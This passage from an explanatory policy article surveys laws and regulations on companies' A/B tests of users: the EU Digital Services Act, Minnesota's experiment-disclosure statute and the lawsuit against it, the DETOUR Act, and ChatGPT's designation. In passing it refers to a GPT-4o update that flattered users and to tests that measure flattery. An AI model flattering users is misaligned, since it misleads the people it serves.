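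These measures all work better if getting caught is expensive. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect users from scam ads. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission* that confirmed breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

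The maximum fine, about $9.9 billion, is roughly what Meta estimated it could lose by verifying every advertiser ($2 billion plus 4.8% of revenue). A company that avoided a loss of that size by deceiving an auditor would break even in the first year if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. If it had only a 10% chance of paying, its expected fine would be about $1 billion, far less than it saved.

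Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Carrier Management reports that Meta's staff calculated the total would exceed the company's profits there. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines, and in 2025 Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations. A fixed fine for each test left out of an experiment register might work the same way, as long as auditors had a reasonable chance of finding the missing tests.

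## What does the law require companies to reveal about tests on users?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law that requires companies to keep a register of tests on users of AI assistants, and without one, a company could not be fined for leaving tests out. Some laws require more limited disclosure. Minnesota requires social media platforms to publish descriptions of their larger tests. The EU lets regulators and vetted researchers request the results of A/B tests from the biggest online services, and from January 2027 these powers will cover at least part of ChatGPT.

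### Does anyone have to approve a test?

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread between users. It left some positive posts out of some people's feeds and some negative posts out of others'. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Facebook had not told the users about the experiment, and the paper caused an outcry. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up.

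The US research ethics rules known as the Common Rule normally require an ethics board to approve a study on people and the participants to give informed consent. But the Common Rule mainly applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as an investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company's test of its own product usually meets neither condition, because the company pays for the test and only wants to know which version to release.

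Facebook's study was closer to ordinary science than most product tests, since two of its authors had worked on it at Cornell University and it was published in a journal. But Cornell's ethics board decided that the study did not need its review, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal later printed an expression of concern, in which it acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Maryland applies the rule to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it, but a company there could still argue that a product test isn't research.

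The DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced in 2019 but Congress has not passed, would change this for online services with more than 100 million users. A service would need informed consent from everyone it placed in a behavioral or psychological experiment. It would have to set up an independent review board with the power to approve, modify or reject such research. At least every 90 days, it would also have to disclose to the public and to the users involved any experiments meant to increase engagement or purchases.

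The disclosure rule would be the most useful part of the bill for an auditor because it would create a rough public register of engagement tests. The review boards seem less practical. The bill defines behavioral research broadly enough to include most A/B tests, since nearly all of them measure what people do. At a company that runs 10,000 tests a year, the board would have to review about 40 every working day. The company would also set up its own board, so members might feel the same pressure as auditors whom a company can replace.

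Requiring approval for tests but not for launches would also have an odd result. The maker of the invented assistant could release version B to all 10 million users without asking anyone, but would need a board's approval and the consent of 500,000 people to test it on them first.

Many people seem to object more to an experiment comparing two policies than to either policy on its own. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports finding this pattern repeatedly in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from health care to self-driving cars. In one example, participants mostly accepted a hospital printing a checklist of safety precautions on doctors' badges, and mostly accepted hanging it on the wall. They objected more when the hospital assigned patients at random to one or the other to find out which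 worked better.

*Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, found instead that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. If so, people may have been angry at Facebook for making feeds gloomier, and the randomization may have mattered little.

The two papers disagree about what people object to, but neither gives a good reason to make testing harder than launching. A company that finds tests too burdensome can release the new version to everyone with no comparison group. Its users would be no safer, and an auditor would lose the best evidence of how the version affected them.

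### Minnesota's list of experiments

Minnesota lets companies run their tests but requires them to publish what they did. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must post on its website a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. It has to describe the experimental conditions, so the rejected versions should appear alongside the winner. For each condition, it must also report how much users viewed or engaged with three kinds of content:

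- content that users say is of high or low quality
- content that does or doesn't fit the preferences users have expressed
- content that breaks the platform's own policies

The duty took effect on July 1, 2025 (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025). It applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in Minnesota (Counsel Stack, *Minnesota Statutes § 325M.32*, 2026).

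The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions* defines a "user" as an account holder located in Minnesota, so a test counts only if it includes 1,000 Minnesotans. The state has about 1.7% of the US population, so a test spread evenly across the country would need roughly 59,000 American users to reach the threshold. Large platforms' main tests would easily qualify, but a company could leave a smaller test off the list, or keep a large one off by excluding users in Minnesota.

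The definitions also limit what counts as an expressed preference. A platform can't infer one from how long someone spends on a post or whether they commented on it, because people often watch and comment on things they dislike. Companies therefore have to report something other than engagement.

The Minnesota Attorney General's *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (2025), written with the help of Ravi Iyer, a psychologist who used to work at Meta, argues that experiments let the public learn the effects of a product decision. It recommends that laws name the metrics companies must include, so that companies can't avoid disclosure by no longer collecting the data. It also argues that naming specific harms would let companies comply without revealing trade secrets, and that compliance should not be too burdensome because platforms already run the tests and store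 the results.

The list would still leave out much of what an auditor needs. A social media platform that had run the invented test of versions A and B would have to describe both versions and report the results for the three kinds of content. It would not have to publish the return rates, say that return visits were the launch metric, or explain why it released B. The section also doesn't provide for anyone to check the descriptions against the company's logs. The Attorney General's own report warns that broad reporting requirements have often had little effect.

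It is unclear whether any platform has posted the required descriptions. The state can take action against companies that don't comply, but there is no public sign that it has done so over this duty. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended the section in 2026 without changing the part on experiments. It only added a duty, starting July 1, 2027, for platforms to explain how they estimate their users' ages.

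### The lawsuit against Minnesota

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the transparency law on June 30, 2025. NetChoice (2025) argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish things they otherwise wouldn't, and that the state could use the disclosures to pressure them into changing what they show people. It also objects that the law is vague, takes trade secrets without compensation and requires data from around the world.

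The complaint about worldwide data is stronger against the clause requiring usage statistics for "all platform account holders" than against the clause on experiments, because the definition of an account holder isn't limited to Minnesota. The experiments clause refers to users, whom the law defines as being in the state.

As of July 2026, NetChoice's page on the case listed nothing after the complaint, so the court had probably not ruled on the law by then. NetChoice sued Minnesota again in April 2026 over a separate law that requires social media platforms to show mental health warnings. *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (Hoggard, 2026) reports that the warning law was on hold on July 1, 2026. That hold does not apply to the list of experiments.

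The second case may still offer clues about the first, because federal judge Nancy Brasel is hearing both. In the warning-label case, the state's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July, argues that courts should treat the warnings as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. A state can generally require a commercial disclosure if it is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome.

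The brief cites two recent rulings that would also help defend the list of experiments. In 2025 a federal appeals court in New York treated a law that makes social networks disclose their moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech. In March 2026 a federal court in California took the same view of a law that makes developers of generative AI summarize their training data. But in 2024 the appeals court that covers California sided with X against a state law requiring platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. None of these rulings binds a court in Minnesota.

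A description of a company's own tests seems easier to defend as factual than a warning that its product may harm people. The burden on companies and the exposure of trade secrets are probably harder issues. Paul Taske, a lawyer at NetChoice, told the Star Tribune that publishing details of algorithms could help bad actors and make US companies less competitive. Releasing the results months after a test would reduce both risks, but the law sets no timetable.

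### Are AI assistants covered in Minnesota?

Minnesota's disclosure law for social media platforms probably doesn't cover chatbots that are separate products. The state defines a social media platform as a service that lets people create, share and view user-generated content, largely for social interaction, sharing or networking, and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are private. The definition also excludes internet search providers, so a company could use the EU's classification of ChatGPT as a search engine to argue that it is exempt in Minnesota.

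If Meta tested two versions of its chatbot on Instagram, it would arguably have to describe the test, because Instagram is clearly a social media platform and the law covers "all product experiments" on its users. Meta probably wouldn't have to describe the same test in a stand-alone chatbot app.

The Attorney General's report favors extending the idea to AI developers, which it says also use experiments widely. It suggests that access to the results would let the public understand how choices about training data affect bias. Lawmakers would have to rewrite the list of results to suit chatbots. A chatbot doesn't choose among posts by other people, so measures such as the share of false claims it endorses would make more sense than views of low-quality content.

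### What EU regulators can demand

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders much stronger rights than Minnesota does, but only over services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Article 40 lets the Commission, or the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, demand the data it needs to check compliance. If either asks, the company must also explain the "design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems.

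Because the law covers "testing", a regulator auditing an optimization loop can ask which versions a company compared, how it measured them and how the results affected the launch. The explanation is only the company's account, but the regulator can also demand the underlying data. The Commission can also inspect the company's premises and interview staff who consent.

The Commission can also order companies to keep evidence. In January 2025 it told X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year. An auditor of a loop would want something close to this, because X had to keep records before anyone knew which changes would matter.

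Regulators can use these powers only to monitor compliance with the Digital Services Act, and they don't have to publish the records they obtain. A parent or journalist would learn about a harmful test only if the regulator decided to disclose it.

### How a researcher can request A/B test results

Vetted researchers can request a large service's non-public data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to people's mental health, to minors and to elections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Recital 13, in its preamble, includes "the results of A/B tests" among its examples of data that researchers can request. The recital helps interpret a binding right, so a company would struggle to argue that test results are exempt as a category.

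A request goes through up to four stages:

1. **Application.** The researcher applies to a national regulator, describing the data and why the project needs it. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. **Decision.** The regulator in the company's EU base has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it won't. It can take longer in justified cases. It also decides how the researcher will get access, for example by receiving a copy of the data or by working in a secure environment.
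3. **Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
4. **Mediation.** A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which must begin within 20 working days of the request and last no more than 40. The company pays for it, and the regulator can decline to take part. If they don't reach an agreement, the regulator's decision stands.

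If every stage takes the maximum time, the procedure lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. A company could run eight 28-day tests one after another in that time. The company could also go to court at any point. The procedure suits research on past tests but is too slow to stop one that is under way.

The rules on objections are fairly favorable to researchers. Under the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure room, but not automatic refusal. Companies should also supply documentation with the data, including codebooks and changelogs. Researchers lacked a changelog when they tried to correct the study of Facebook's news feed during the 2020 election.

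A company may object more effectively by saying it doesn't have the data. The regulation allows for the possibility that requested data may not exist, and it doesn't require companies to store every test in case a researcher asks. If a company never measured a harm and deleted the conversations after 30 days, a researcher couldn't calculate that harm.

Researchers also have to describe the data they want, which is hard if they don't know that a test took place. Companies must publish catalogues of their available data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. Researchers may ask for data that isn't listed, but the regulator might consider a request for all A/B tests that affected the tone of an assistant's replies in a given year too broad to be necessary and proportionate. A request about one release, such as the GPT-4o update that flattered users, would be easier to justify.

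The system is too new to judge by its results. The rules took effect on October 29, 2025, so the first decisions weren't due until about late February 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the procedure to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, are taking readers away from news sites. A request for the experiments Google ran before launching the summaries would be an even better test of the system.

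### ChatGPT becomes a "search engine"

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, and the threshold for designation is 45 million.

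The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being, and be independently audited every year. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that it must give vetted researchers access to data and publish an ad repository. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data that is public on ChatGPT's interface, though this won't help much with private chats.

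The law also requires a risk assessment before a company deploys a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. This is the closest the EU comes to a check before launch for an ordinary assistant, though the company does the assessment itself. OpenAI might not have done one for the flattering GPT-4o update, because it didn't expect a routine update to be dangerous. Regulators could make the rule more useful by requiring an assessment for any new default model.

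### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

People use ChatGPT for many conversations that involve no web search. It isn't clear whether the new duties apply to those.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation narrowly, as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the conversational part. Vermeulen and Lemoine also describe the duties as applying to the search function. They note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, but say this is normal. For example, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages.

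The law requires companies to assess risks from their service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a related system, which would widen the law's coverage. The Commission may agree, since it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can now investigate the designated services and, where applicable, "any related system". It has not said that this includes ordinary chat.

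Whether the law covers ordinary chat as well as web search will affect which tests researchers can study. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether they were right to shout at their sister probably won't trigger a web search. If the law excludes such conversations, OpenAI could refuse to share the results of a test that measured flattery in them.

Researchers could get around part of this problem when the same model writes both chat replies and search answers. A version that flatters people in chat will tend to flatter them in search too, so a researcher could request the records of the model's launch tests on the grounds that those tests affect search answers. This should work for a new model or for a change to a system prompt that chat and search share, but not for a feature that search doesn't use, such as a companion-style voice.

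Other stand-alone assistants will have none of these duties unless the Commission designates them too. Assistants built into an already designated service, as AI Overviews are in Google Search, may be covered through that service.

### The EU AI Act and bills in Congress

The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves, however people use them. It requires companies that make general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of what the model is "designed to optimise for", and to give it to the AI Office on request. That description should cover reward signals used in training. It is less likely to cover the metrics used to decide which model to launch, because a company can choose whichever of two finished models brings more return visits without having trained either to increase them. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself, but gives researchers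 no right to request data.

The AI Act has consent rules that apply when companies test high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. An ordinary assistant isn't in the high-risk category.

Congress has considered the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a rough US equivalent of the EU's researcher access. It would let researchers request platform data for projects approved by the National Science Foundation. But it was written for social media, so like Minnesota's law, it would probably not cover stand-alone assistants. Newer bills on the most advanced AI models focus on dangerous capabilities, and a model can pass every test for those and still flatter its users.

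### How these rights compare with what an audit needs

The table compares the three strongest rights with the access an auditor of an optimization loop would need. The EU columns cover the case where the test falls within the designated service.

| What the auditor needs | Minnesota's public list (social media only) | Vetted researchers in the EU | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch metrics and reward signals | Only how the platform weighs quality and preferences when ranking content | On request, if relevant to a systemic risk | Yes |
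| A complete register of tests | Descriptions of tests on 1,000 or more Minnesotans | No, only the data they ask for | Can demand a list |
| Who got each version | No | On request, probably in a secure environment | Yes |
| Results for each version | For three kinds of content | On request, if the company has them | Yes |
| Launch memos and interviews | No | Unlikely | Yes, if staff agree to interviews |
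| Archived versions and holdout groups | No | Only if the company kept them | Can order the company to keep documents |
| New tests or measures | No | No | No explicit power |

The Commission could already carry out most of an audit of ChatGPT's tests, if it had enough skilled staff and the law turned out to cover ordinary chat. Vetted researchers could do a useful part of the audit, but slowly. Neither can count on the company having kept the version that lost a test or created a holdout group.

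Lawmakers could fix the problem of missing records fairly easily by requiring companies to keep the experiment record and the tested versions for a year or two after each major launch. Both would then still be available to researchers who wait eight months for access. Holdout groups are harder because companies have to create them before the launch.
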